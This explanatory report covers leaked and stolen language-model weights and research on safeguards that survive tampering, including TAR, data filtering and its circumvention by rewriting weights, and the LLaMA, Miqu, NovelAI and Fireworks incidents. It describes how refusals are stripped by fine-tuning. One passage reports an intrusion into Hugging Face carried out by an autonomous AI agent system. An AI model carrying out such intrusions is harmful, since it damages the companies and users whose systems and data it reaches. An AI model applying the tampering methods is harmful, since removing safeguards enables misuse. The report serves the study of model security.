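# Leaked and stolen model weights as a way to obtain AI models without durable safeguards

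## What are model weights, and what makes a safeguard durable?

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, has billions of them, stored as ordinary files. Anyone with a copy of the files can run the model on their own machines and change it. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and let customers use the model only over the internet. Others publish the weights for download, and these models are called open-weight models. A weight leak makes weights public without the developer's permission. Weight theft is taking weights without permission, whether the thief keeps, sells or publishes them.

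Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it to remove its safeguards, so researchers have spent several years looking for safeguards that survive retraining. Leaks and theft matter to this work because how useful these safeguards are depends partly on what other weights are in circulation.

### From raw text to a released model

Training runs in stages. In pretraining, the longest stage, a program feeds the model trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and adjusts the weights after each batch so that the model predicts the next token a little better. The resulting base model continues text fluently and holds most of the knowledge the finished model will have, but nobody has yet trained it to follow instructions or refuse requests.

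*Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) lists the training stages that usually come next. Midtraining adds specialised data such as code and mathematics. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller and more select data set, then teaches the model to follow instructions. This stage also includes safety examples, and a last round of preference or reinforcement learning rewards the answers the developer prefers, including refusals of harmful requests. A developer who does the instruction training but leaves out the refusals gets a helpful-only model, an internal version that follows harmful instructions as readily as harmless ones.

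A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one point during training, so one project produces many checkpoints, some far more useful to an outsider than others. The base model has no refusals to remove, but it also lacks the later training. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that gains in capability increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after initial training.

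### Where a safeguard can sit

A developer can put protection in the systems around a hosted model, in the model's trained behaviour, or in gaps in its knowledge.

System-level safeguards are the filters, monitoring and account bans that run around a hosted model. They don't restrict someone who has the weights and runs the model outside the developer's servers. A developer can ship a filter with open weights, but users can trivially switch it off (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, 2026). The developer also cannot withdraw a model once others have its weights. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its hosted model GPT-4o after outside evaluators found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a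 month.

Trained behaviour travels with the weights, so a model that refuses to help with a weapon on the developer's servers will at first also refuse on a stranger's computer. The stranger can then tamper with the model by changing its weights, usually through further training, to remove the safeguard or restore a capability. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) measured how well refusals withstand tampering in 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters (individual weights), five of which had special defences. The study ran nine kinds of tampering against each model. For each pairing of model and tampering method, it searched over 40 configurations and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a general-knowledge test by no more than a tenth. All 21 models ended above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how fully and convincingly a model complies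 with harmful requests. Larger size did not protect a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which reached 0.93 after training on 64 harmful examples. Further training on harmless data also weakened refusals.

One explanation is that safety fine-tuning leaves the model's underlying abilities intact. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes it as a "wrapper" that suppresses those abilities. A little more training removes this suppression.

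A safeguard is harder to remove if the model never learned the hazardous knowledge, because there is no hidden capability to recover. If a developer removes hazardous material from the training data (data filtering), anyone who wants the capability has to teach it to the model. According to Casper and colleagues, filtering out whole scientific domains has so far produced more durable safeguards, but filtering for toxicity or narrow scientific topics has not, and one test of filtering on gpt-oss found it ineffective.

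*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) calls a safeguard durable if changing the weights cannot remove it, or if removing it this way is significantly harder. In practice, safeguards can meet only the second, weaker condition. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard. Tamper resistance is therefore measured by how much data, computing power and skill it takes to make the safeguard fail. Qi and colleagues compare it to the rating of a safe. A TL-15 certificate means that the safe withstands an expert with a limited set of common tools for fifteen minutes, but it doesn't cover other tools or longer attempts. For language models, tamper resistance is usually measured in fine-tuning steps, each of which adjusts the weights once after a batch of examples. The number of steps means little without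 a description of the attack.

### TAR: training against simulated tampering

In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues presented a method called Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). It works on a finished model, in their case Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and has two phases. In the first, training pushes the model's internal activity on hazardous text towards random patterns. On its own, this safeguard appears to work until someone fine-tunes the model.

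The second phase is a rehearsal. The training program simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model for 64 steps on hazardous text. It measures how much the attacker has recovered, goes back to the weights as they stood before the attack, and adjusts them so that the same attack would end in a worse place. It repeats this 750 times. Written as an objective, the program looks for weights θ that minimise

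λ₁ · E[ L_TR( attack(θ) ) ] + λ₂ · L_retain(θ)

Here attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated attack, and E is the average over such attacks. L_TR is high when the attacker succeeds, and L_retain is high when the model gets worse at ordinary text. The two λs set the balance between these two losses.

The choice of L_TR matters a lot. Tamirisa and colleagues chose to maximise the attacked model's entropy on hazardous text, so that it spreads its predictions almost evenly over all possible tokens. With this goal, the attacker's progress stayed flat throughout the simulated run. When they maximised the model's prediction errors instead, the model made huge errors in the attacker's first few steps but then recovered quickly.

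The team tested TAR on WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark of expert knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security that serves as a harmless proxy for weapons knowledge. Guessing scores 25%. On the biology questions, the original Llama model scored 70.5% and the TAR model 28.1%. After 26 different fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long, the TAR model averaged 35.2%, while a model treated with an older unlearning method recovered to 64.9%. TAR also reduced general ability, lowering accuracy on other subjects from 67.3% to 54.7%. Using a lower λ₁ reduced that loss somewhat but also made the model less resistant to tampering. TAR helped much less when the team applied it to refusals. After tampering, attacks on the model still succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for ordinary refusal training.

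The first version of the paper claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps. Qi and colleagues reran several of the attacks with the original code, changing little except the random order of the attacker's data, and some of the runs broke the safeguard. Tamirisa and colleagues traced the discrepancy to a data-loading library that had been overriding their random seeds. As a result, the test attacks had presented data only in orders already used in the simulated attacks that trained the model. After fixing this, they reported consistent resistance for 500 steps and variable results at 1,000.

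Later tests of TAR had less favourable results. Hossain and colleagues found that a released TAR model scored about 0.18 on a hard general-knowledge test before any tampering, against about 0.45 for the undefended model. TAR lowered the worst harmfulness score by 0.12. When they applied TAR to three models themselves, it helped slightly on one and had no effect on the other two. These tests measure compliance with harmful requests, where TAR had never done well, so they are weaker evidence about its use on hazardous knowledge. Citing the review by Casper and colleagues, Hossain and colleagues also note that developers of defences like TAR often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while outside testers put the state of the art at several hundred.

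### Deep Ignorance: leaving the knowledge out

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) applied the safeguard from the start of training. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. They used the full data for some models, and for the others they removed biology that might help someone make a weapon.

Their filter has two stages. First, a keyword list flags every document that contains two or more of its terms. Another language model compiled the list from about 24,000 papers on hazardous biology. Over 90% of documents pass this stage, which reduces the computing needed. A small classifier then reads the rest to decide which to discard. The whole pipeline used less than 1% as much computing as training the model. In the strictest variant, the team skipped the classifier and discarded every flagged document, about 8% of the pretraining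 documents. They saw no loss of ability outside biology.

They then fine-tuned the models on hazardous-biology papers for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this training throughout, more than ten times as long as models protected by the best methods that developers apply after pretraining. Fine-tuning on unrelated text quickly undid one of those methods, but it did not restore knowledge of hazardous biology in the filtered models.

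O'Brien and colleagues say that the attack took 17 hours on two data-centre chips, and that someone able to run 100 steps can run several thousand more with few extra resources. They suspect that the main bottleneck would be good data. The WMDP questions and papers cost over $200,000 to assemble, and a truly dangerous collection would require rarer expertise.

The filtered models have a clear weakness: they can use hazardous text supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions from paper abstracts and included the relevant abstract in each prompt. The filtered models answered well because they could still read and reason about material they had never learned. Adding a method that disrupts the model's processing of hazardous text blocked this, but no combination of defences held when the attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage. O'Brien and colleagues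 remark that someone who already has the right passage may gain little from the model. This is more plausible for simple look-up questions than for long technical work, which their multiple-choice tests did not cover.

### Revisions in 2026

In October 2026, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues re-examined the original Deep Ignorance checkpoints in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They raised the mathematical objection that different weights can produce the same outputs but learn at different speeds. For example, a toy model that multiplies its input by a·b gives identical outputs with a = 1, b = 1 and with a = 10, b = 0.1. But one small training step changes the product in proportion to a² + b², which is 2 in the first version and about 100 in the second. The second version therefore learns about fifty times faster, even though both contain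 the same information. Large models can be rewritten in similar ways with almost no computation.

Rosati and colleagues rewrote the checkpoints in this way and attacked each with 293 updates on WMDP biology, three times over.

| Model | Numerical form | Median updates to reach 60% in training | Final training accuracy | Final accuracy on held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | As released | 125 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
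| Unfiltered | Rewritten to learn slowly | 225 | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| Filtered | As released | 150 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered | Rewritten to learn fast | 125 | 69.3% | 54.0% |

The filtered model in its fast form caught up with the unfiltered one in training, and the unfiltered model in its slow form looked about as resistant as the filtered one, even though it still had all its knowledge. Rosati and colleagues call the original tamper resistance an artefact at one point, but elsewhere they limit the conclusion to these runs and this budget. The narrower reading is safer because the attack was far shorter than 10,000 steps and the filtered model still trailed by six points on held-out questions. Even so, anyone who quotes a number of steps for a filtered model now needs to say whether the attacker was allowed to rewrite it first.

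Other 2026 work suggests that small models can recover filtered capabilities with little fine-tuning. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) studied models with up to 3 billion parameters and found that fine-tuning restored the capability that filtering had targeted, modeling viral proteins. The two smallest models had recovered fully by the first check, at 500 steps.

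In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to strengthen filtering. Using medicine as a harmless stand-in, they removed medical documents from the training data and, every 50 steps of pretraining, trained the model to get worse at a portion of the removed text. They then counted how many tokens of medical text an attacker needed before the model predicted such text as well as an unfiltered one. For a model with 1 billion parameters, the attacker needed 2.09 million tokens, compared with 0.10 million for filtering alone. The advantage grew with model size, from 3 times in the smallest model to 20 times in the largest. Still, 2.09 million tokens is only about a ten-thousandth of what the model saw in pretraining. It is also far below the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two papers used different measures, and a model can probably learn to predict the wording of medical papers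 long before it can answer an expert's questions.

### The attacker who has another model

In their threat model, Tamirisa and colleagues assumed that no attacker would spend a significant fraction of the original pretraining cost on tampering, because someone with that much computing could train their own model without safeguards. The assumption is reasonable, and it implies that a safeguard in one set of weights does not restrict someone who can get another set.

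Training another model is the most expensive way to get one. Weights can also leak to the public, as those of Meta's LLaMA did in 2023, and stealing them may cost far less than pretraining. TAR and data filtering increase the training steps, tokens and money needed to tamper with a model, but only for the model they protect. How much that increase is worth depends on whether an attacker can get a comparable model without that protection through a leak or theft.

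## What happened when Meta's LLaMA weights leaked in 2023?

On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. According to Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), academics, industry laboratories and people in government and civil society could apply for access, which Meta granted case by case under a licence for non-commercial research. Meta said these limits were partly meant to prevent misuse.

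Meta sent approved applicants a link to download the weights, so every approval put a complete copy on a machine that Meta did not control. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft did not take this risk with their newest models, which they kept on their own servers at the time.

### The leak and the takedowns

A week later, on 3 March, a user of the anonymous message board 4chan posted a torrent of the models. A torrent lets people download a file in pieces from one another's computers, without a central host. Most accounts give this date, though Tech Newsday's *Meta's LLaMA leaks* (2023) puts the post a day earlier. The Verge's *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online* reported that Matthew Di Ferrante, a machine-learning engineer, compared the files with the official download and found that they matched. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reported that this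 was the first time a major technology company's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public.

Meta would not discuss the source of the leak with The Verge. The most detailed account comes from Shawn Presser, an independent researcher who helped spread the files and published an interview transcript under the username shawwn. Presser thought the leaker was an approved applicant, not a Meta employee, because the torrent included, apparently by accident, a download link that Meta had sent to an applicant. Presser publicised the link, and Meta disabled it within two hours. About ninety minutes later, Presser had put up another copy.

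CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reported that someone also submitted a request to add the torrent link to Meta's code page for LLaMA. The request needed no special access, since anyone can propose changes to a public code page of this kind.

In the week of 6 March, Meta began to demand takedowns. One demand went to a user of the code-hosting site GitHub, whose page Vice found offline. Clément Delangue, head of the model-hosting company Hugging Face, warned people not to upload the weights. The largest documented takedown followed on 20 March, when Meta (2023) sent GitHub a copyright notice about one of Presser's pages. Meta's agent had looked at a sample of other users' copies of the page and believed that all or most of the copies also infringed Meta's rights, so GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 403 pages.

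The notice worked because GitHub hosts files and responds to legal demands. A torrent has no such host, and a copyright notice doesn't delete copies people have already downloaded. Meta could remove LLaMA from the places where it was easiest to find, which probably reduced casual downloads, but it could not recall the weights. Its licence and notices mainly restrained people who wanted to stay within the law. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, noted the irony that bad actors would use the leaked model while conscientious researchers respected Meta's copyright.

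### What the files contained

All four models were base models, so they had no refusals to remove. Presser compared using them to autocomplete. To learn about relativity, a user would type the start of an explanation and let the model finish it, rather than ask a question.

The LLaMA models were strong for their time. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) reported in *LLaMA* that the 13-billion-parameter version beat OpenAI's GPT-3 on most benchmarks, although GPT-3 had more than ten times as many parameters. The largest version was competitive with the best models from Google and DeepMind, though a few points behind them on a broad test of academic knowledge. Touvron and colleagues judged that none of four earlier open models, including Meta's OPT and the collaborative project BLOOM, could compete with those Google and DeepMind models.

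In June 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley questioned Meta and gave an example of the effect of LLaMA's lack of refusal training. Writing for the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023), they reported that ChatGPT refused to write a note in which the writer pretends to be someone's son and asks for money, while LLaMA wrote it. They reported that LLaMA also answered requests involving self-harm, crime and antisemitism.

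The leak therefore involved no tampering in the sense used so far. The only safeguards were the application form and the licence, both outside the weights, and the person who posted the torrent bypassed both for everyone else. Refusal training would have been easy to remove. Data filtering might have lasted longer, but the filters Touvron and colleagues describe were meant to improve quality, and removed duplicates, pages in unwanted languages and badly written text.

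### What people built within weeks

Two obstacles still stood between the files and a useful private chatbot. The models needed expensive hardware, and they did not follow instructions.

Georgi Gerganov, a developer in Bulgaria, reduced the first obstacle on 10 March with a program called *llama.cpp* (2023), which Gerganov described as "hacked in an evening". It ran LLaMA on an ordinary laptop using quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits. The programmer Simon Willison tried it at once and explained in *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment* (2023) that quantisation shrank the 13-billion-parameter model to just under 8 gigabytes. Within three days, other people had the smallest model running, very slowly, on a Raspberry Pi hobby computer and on a phone.

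The leaked models that early users ran on their laptops were much weaker than the largest one. Touvron and colleagues had reported that the 7-billion-parameter model scored 11.0% on a set of school mathematics problems and the next size up scored 17.8%, while the largest scored 50.9%. Early users who said they had a GPT-3 at home were still right on many benchmarks.

In *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development*, Willison describes the lack of instruction training as LLaMA's biggest weakness. On 13 March, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) at Stanford University showed in *Alpaca* how cheaply it could be fixed. They started with 175 human-written instructions and answers. They used these as examples to prompt text-davinci-003, a model hosted by OpenAI, which generated 52,000 more for less than $500. They then fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA on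 the results, which took three hours on eight data-centre chips and cost less than $100.

The five student authors compared answers from Alpaca and text-davinci-003 without knowing which model had written which, and preferred Alpaca's 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times. This near tie is weaker evidence of equal ability than it seems, because the questions were mostly everyday tasks such as writing emails. The team behind the next chatbot remarked that good chatbots answer these questions so well that people struggle to tell the chatbots apart.

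That next chatbot was Vicuna, which university researchers announced on 30 March. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) reports fine-tuning LLaMA on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online. Training cost about $140 for the 7-billion-parameter version and $300 for the 13-billion one. When GPT-4 graded answers to 80 questions, the larger version's total score was 92% of ChatGPT's. The team called this test non-scientific and noted that Vicuna was poor at reasoning and mathematics.

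Fine-tuning LLaMA took far less computing than training it. LMSYS gives 135,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one chip) for Meta's original training of the 13-billion-parameter model. Vicuna took eight chips one day, or 192 GPU-hours, about one seven-hundredth as much. At roughly $1.56 per GPU-hour, the price implied by Vicuna's training cost, the base model's training would have cost about $210,000. The largest LLaMA occupied 2,048 chips for about 21 days, which would have cost $1.6 million at the same price, excluding salaries and failed experiments. The leak let people avoid the expense of training a base model. Anyone who fine-tuned the leaked LLaMA could stay far below the spending limit that Tamirisa and colleagues assumed for TAR's attackers and still end up with a capable model.

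Whoever fine-tuned the model also decided whether the chatbot would refuse any requests. Taori and colleagues wrote that they had not designed adequate safety measures. They put a content filter and a watermark on their public demonstration, but acknowledged that people could get around both by training their own version. They soon closed the demonstration, citing hosting costs and the inadequacy of the filter. They asked Meta for guidance before publishing any weights, but the recipe and the data were already public.

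Other people left refusals out on purpose. The compatibility notes in *Eric Hartford's 'uncensored' WizardLM 30B GGML* show that a 30-billion-parameter chatbot tuned not to refuse was in circulation by about 19 May, less than three months after the base model leaked. Cognitive Computations' *WizardLM-13B-Uncensored*, which describes a smaller related model, warns that it "has no guardrails" and holds users responsible for whatever they do with it.

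An approved applicant could have built any of these systems from a lawful copy of the weights, and some builders probably did. *Runaway LLaMA* reports that the software engineer Alfredo Ortega turned LLaMA into a chatbot that users prompted into hate speech, and that he told reporters the weights were a legitimate download. But the leak let more people use and improve each new tool. Some of the tools have outlasted the model. In February 2026, Willison wrote that Gerganov's influence on running models locally was hard to overstate. Anyone who obtained other weights could now use the same kind of software.

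### The dispute over harm

Spam and fraud were the first worries. The security researcher Jeffrey Ladish told people to expect large amounts of personalised spam and phishing, and called releasing such models a terrible idea. Willison, though delighted by the technology, listed romance scams, disinformation and automated radicalisation among its likely uses. He also noted that a model on a private laptop was not subject to even the limited controls that companies like OpenAI placed on their hosted models.

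Two computer scientists at Princeton University, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, doubted that a wave of abuse would follow. They argued in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *The LLaMA is out of the bag* that the hard part of spamming is finding the few people who will fall for the scam, not writing the text. Some spammers deliberately write unconvincing messages so that only the most gullible reply. If so, a machine that writes better messages more cheaply adds little. Vipul Ved Prakash, a co-founder of the AI company Together who had earlier helped build a widely used spam filter, said that spammers would not use language models at all because they had cheaper methods.

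This argument works well for bulk email but less well for scams that depend on conversation. Narayanan and Kapoor thought the larger threat was a model that could hold a personalised exchange with its target. Presser was optimistic about the leak overall but described the same danger, a program that telephones elderly people all day to trick them out of their bank details. Scammers' time limits that kind of fraud, and a model that could run continuously would relax the limit. Whether the LLaMA of spring 2023 was good enough to do this is a separate question.

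Narayanan and Kapoor knew of no documented malicious use of language models outside a research study, although slightly weaker open models such as GPT-J had been available for years. They wrote that if reports of malicious use stayed rare in the months after the leak, people should reconsider the risk.

The letter from Senators Blumenthal and Hawley, sent three months later, gives partial evidence of what happened. The senators had every reason to collect the worst cases. They cited people who used LLaMA to write profiles and automate conversations on Tinder, as well as Alpaca, which they said Stanford had taken down over incorrect and troubling answers. They cited no case of fraud or cybercrime involving LLaMA, but wrote that it was easy to imagine criminals adopting the model and that the full scope of abuse remained to be seen.

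This is evidence against an immediate and highly visible wave of harm, but it is little evidence against smaller or quieter abuse. When a fraudster uses a hosted model, the provider has records that it can search. No company has such records for a model run on a private machine, and a phishing email does not reveal which program wrote it. Narayanan and Kapoor thought it unlikely that malicious uses had gone unreported, because people had already noticed plenty of careless ones, such as students' essays and machine-written submissions to a science-fiction magazine. But an editor who receives hundreds of bad stories has a reason to complain in public, while the victim of a good scam may never learn that a machine was involved. Neither side measured harm. Doing so properly would require distinguishing LLaMA from other models and leaked copies from approved ones, and there is little evidence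 for making either distinction.

Critics also disagreed with Meta about whether it could have avoided the leak. Senators Blumenthal and Hawley, members of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law, accepted that open models help research and competition, but thought that Meta should have expected the weights to spread. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, what it had done to stop them from passing on the files, and whether it had considered letting researchers use the model only on Meta's servers. Hosting the model this way would have let Meta cut off anyone who abused it, but would also have prevented much of the research that requires the weights themselves.

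A Meta spokesperson acknowledged that some people had tried to get around the approval process but said that the release still balanced responsibility with openness. *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I* (Guzman, 2023) reported that the company would continue its open research. In June, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg defended openness by pointing to the limited abilities of current systems, according to The Decoder's *Meta is a leader in open-source AI*.

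Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a policy research organisation, told CyberScoop that LLaMA had ended up "in the worst place of all", still relatively closed to the general public but accessible to every malicious actor who looked for it. Stella Biderman, who directed the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI, expected the leak to damage trust between companies and the academics they share their work with, and to make later releases harder.

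### How long the leaked weights were special

Christopher Manning, who directed Stanford's AI laboratory, did not consider the release an unacceptable risk. Manning argued in VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat* that LLaMA was smaller and less capable than the largest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. By June, an institute backed by the government of the United Arab Emirates had also openly released Falcon, a 40-billion-parameter model that Manning considered better. Manning thought language models would have spread in much the same way without LLaMA.

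Confino (2023), in *Mark Zuckerberg just made Meta's A.I. models open source*, reported that on 18 July Meta made the next version, Llama 2, free for research and commercial use. This ended most of LLaMA's remaining scarcity. The decision followed a long internal argument. Five people told The New York Times (2023) that Meta's legal and policy teams had resisted when its Paris researchers asked to release a model as open source, and that executives had debated in early 2023 whether to be cautious or move quickly. Llama 2 included both base models and chat versions with refusal training, so a person who wanted a model without refusals could now start from a lawful download.

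How long the leak gave people something they could not get lawfully depends on what they needed:

| What the person needed | Lawful source for people without Meta's approval | Time after the leak |
|---|---|---|
| A model that could write passable text | GPT-J and other open models | None, as it was already available |
| A model about as good as the best LLaMA | Falcon, if Manning's judgement is right | About three months |
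| A comparable model from Meta, with commercial use allowed | Llama 2 | Four and a half months |

The first row matters for the dispute over spam because a spammer with modest needs gained almost nothing from the leak. The second row is the best estimate for someone who wanted the capability itself. Three months is short, but people built most of the tools described above in that time.

There is little reason to expect a stronger model to lose its advantage as quickly. LLaMA's advantage disappeared quickly because other developers were close behind and willing to publish, and because Meta changed its own policy. Weights that leaked from a developer with a longer lead and no plan to publish would keep their advantage until an open model caught up. LLaMA got half of a set of school mathematics problems right, so its low count of reported harms and lack of visible disasters are very weak evidence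 about a model that could help an expert develop a weapon. Manning's defence rested partly on LLaMA's size, and Zuckerberg conceded that the case for openness would need reconsidering if AI reached superintelligence.

Some lessons from the LLaMA leak apply to models of any capability. One dishonest or careless recipient is enough to defeat an approval process, and the risk grows with the number of copies a developer hands out. Developers can send copyright notices to hosting companies, but this doesn't affect private copies.

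It is harder to predict how well cheap fine-tuning would work on a model leaked today. Alpaca and Vicuna closed much of the visible gap to the commercial chatbots of early 2023 for a few hundred dollars, partly by training on those chatbots' answers. Training done after the base model is built now contributes more of the gains in capability, so a leaked base model would probably be further from its developer's finished product, and a few hundred dollars would close less of the gap. A leaked copy of the finished product would only need its refusals removed.

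The comparison is also limited because Meta had deliberately sent the weights to outsiders, so nobody had to break into its systems. The case is good evidence about sharing weights on the strength of recipients' promises, but it gives almost no information about how hard it would be to steal weights that a developer never shares.

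## Which other weights have leaked or been stolen?

LLaMA leaked without a break-in, but a few months earlier, in October 2022, an intruder had stolen an image model from the company NovelAI, and the files soon became public. In January 2024, a customer's employee leaked a language model belonging to the French developer Mistral. In October 2026, criminals gained access to unfinished models that customers stored with Fireworks AI, a company that runs and trains models for other businesses. As of early December 2026, there is no publicly confirmed theft of a complete frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time).

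### NovelAI: stolen and published

NovelAI, which sold subscriptions to a story-writing service, added an anime-style image generator on 3 October 2022. The generator was a modified version of Stable Diffusion, whose weights Stability AI and its partners had published that August. NovelAI had trained it further on a large collection of tagged illustrations.

NovelAI announced that someone had breached its GitHub account and secondary repositories on 6 October, three days after the launch, and that proprietary software and source code had leaked. A torrent that soon spread from 4chan also contained the weights of the image models. A leak through these repositories suggests that NovelAI kept the weights, or the credentials needed to reach them, close to its code.

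Image models of this kind have no refusals to remove, since they draw what the prompt describes. The standard Stable Diffusion software came with a filter that blanked out explicit pictures after the model had drawn them, but this was a system-level safeguard that a user could switch off. NovelAI also offered its subscribers two versions of the model, a "curated" one meant to keep explicit material out and a "full" one that included it. The torrent contained both, so anyone who downloaded it could avoid whatever protection the curated version had by using the full one.

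The people who downloaded the files gained less than the word "theft" suggests, because most of the capability was already public in Stable Diffusion. They gained NovelAI's specialised training, and they could easily combine it with other people's. Two models fine-tuned from the same original can often be merged by taking a weighted average of each pair of corresponding weights:

θ_new = α · θ₁ + (1 − α) · θ₂

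Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the two sets of weights, and α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much each contributes. The calculation needs no training and takes minutes on a home computer. Hobbyists merged the leaked weights with other versions of Stable Diffusion and published the results under new names. After a few rounds of merging, it was hard to tell which public anime models contained stolen material, and removing the original files would have made little difference.

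### Miqu: a customer's copy

In late January 2024 an unknown account uploaded a language model called "miqu", with 70 billion parameters and no explanation of where it came from. Users noticed that its answers resembled those of Mistral's hosted models. On 31 January Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed on X that it was a quantised and watermarked version of an old Mistral model, leaked by an "over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers". Mistral had retrained the model from Meta's Llama 2 to start working with a few selected customers quickly, and had finished the pretraining in September 2023.

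The model leaked in much the same way as LLaMA. Mistral had put a copy on machines it did not control, and one person there passed it on. A watermark can help a developer work out whose copy leaked and may deter other employees from leaking, but it doesn't stop anyone from running the files. Mistral's response was milder than Meta's. Mensch suggested on the upload's page that the uploader consider crediting the company.

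Miqu was closer to a finished product when it leaked than LLaMA had been. It already followed instructions, so nobody had to fine-tune it to do so, as the Alpaca and Vicuna projects had done with LLaMA. Any refusals it had were ordinary trained behaviour, which a little fine-tuning removes.

The leaker published only quantised copies. These are enough to run a model, but standard training software is designed for more precise numbers. Users converted the files back to a 16-bit format, which made them trainable again but could not restore the lost detail. They then produced many variants, especially for fiction and role-play. Quantisation therefore meant somewhat lower quality and a little extra work for the people who obtained the files, but it did not prevent tampering.

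Miqu, too, was only briefly better than the models people could lawfully download. In April 2024 Meta published the weights of Llama 3, and in Meta's own tests human raters preferred the 70-billion-parameter version to Mistral Medium, the hosted model that miqu most resembled. If miqu was no better than Mistral Medium, its lead lasted less than three months, about as long as that of the largest LLaMA.

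### Fireworks AI: unfinished models at a hosting company

Fireworks AI sells access to open-weight models and lets customers train their own versions on its machines. It has more than 10,000 customers. A company like this is an attractive target because one break-in can expose the data and models of many businesses.

David (2026), in *Fireworks AI Breach*, reconstructs two intrusions in October 2026 from the companies' own notices. On 6 October Fireworks found that someone was misusing its internal credentials. It reported in its first bulletin that the intruder had reached settings used in some customers' evaluation jobs, including stored access keys, and that it had no evidence of access to customers' models or datasets. The second intrusion began on 23 October with an attack on an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines. A day later the attacker used this access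 to get into the development machines and run a program there.

On 9 November, after an investigation with the security firm Palo Alto Networks, Fireworks revised its account of the damage. It said the intruder had reached "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts. "Secrets" here means passwords and access keys.

The clearest reports link the models to the first intrusion. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg report, says the finding came from the investigation of the early-October breach, as does David. It is less clear whether the second intrusion also reached models. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, says the losses on 24 October included datasets and "other AI-related data", which could include weights.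 杨's (2026) Chinese summary of the bulletin, *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, lists what the attackers accessed without dividing it between the two intrusions.

Whether the thieves got anything usable depends partly on what "incomplete" means. 杨's wording translates as "unfinished model weights", which suggests checkpoints from training runs still in progress. Such a checkpoint can be usable, and one saved near the end of a run may be almost as good as the final model. If "incomplete" instead means that some of the files were missing, the model probably would not run, because the calculation passes through every layer. Fireworks' business relies on open-weight models, so many of its customers' models were probably adaptations of weights that anyone can download. Stealing an adapted model would give a thief the customer's specialised training but very little new general capability. None of these accounts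 names an affected model, describes its safeguards or reports that anyone published or sold it.

The attackers may not have wanted the weights. Fireworks attributed the activity to a financially motivated group that practises "LLMjacking", in which criminals hijack a company's access to AI models and resell it. According to Greig, incident responders at Google had seen fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a day, and totals of up to $1 million at some organisations before anyone cut off the access. This is a better business for criminals than selling weights because the victim pays for the computing, whereas someone who steals a large model has to find the hardware to run it.

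Stolen access keys can still lead to the theft of weights later. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had given Fireworks a key to one of its storage areas. David reports that an intruder used that key to read records of coding sessions and found more credentials in them, which led to a tampered software extension. Nobody has confirmed that one group was responsible for every step, but the incident shows that a developer that guards its own servers well can still lose data through a supplier.

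Hugging Face, the largest host of open models, had an intrusion in July 2026. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an attack that an autonomous AI agent system carried out from start to finish. The company found unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with public models. About three days after detecting the intrusion, the company was still working out whether the intruder had reached customers' data.

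### The "numbat" upload and the problem of verification

In November 2026 an anonymous account uploaded what it said was an unreleased Anthropic model, in 772 files totalling about 7.7 terabytes. In *numbat*, burner22 claimed that this was a checkpoint with about 14 trillion parameters, saved when pretraining was about 93% complete, but declined to explain how it had been obtained. The evidence offered was that the codename had appeared in leaked Anthropic source code in March and that the files were consistent with one another. This is weak evidence, because the code had been public for eight months and a program can generate consistent files full of meaningless numbers. Observers called the upload likely fake. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, partly to improve the security of its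 weights. *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training as Sabotage Allegations Swirl* (Wright, 2026) reported him as adding that no security incident, or credible concern about one, had caused the delay. This is indirect evidence against the upload being genuine, which nobody had publicly confirmed by early December.

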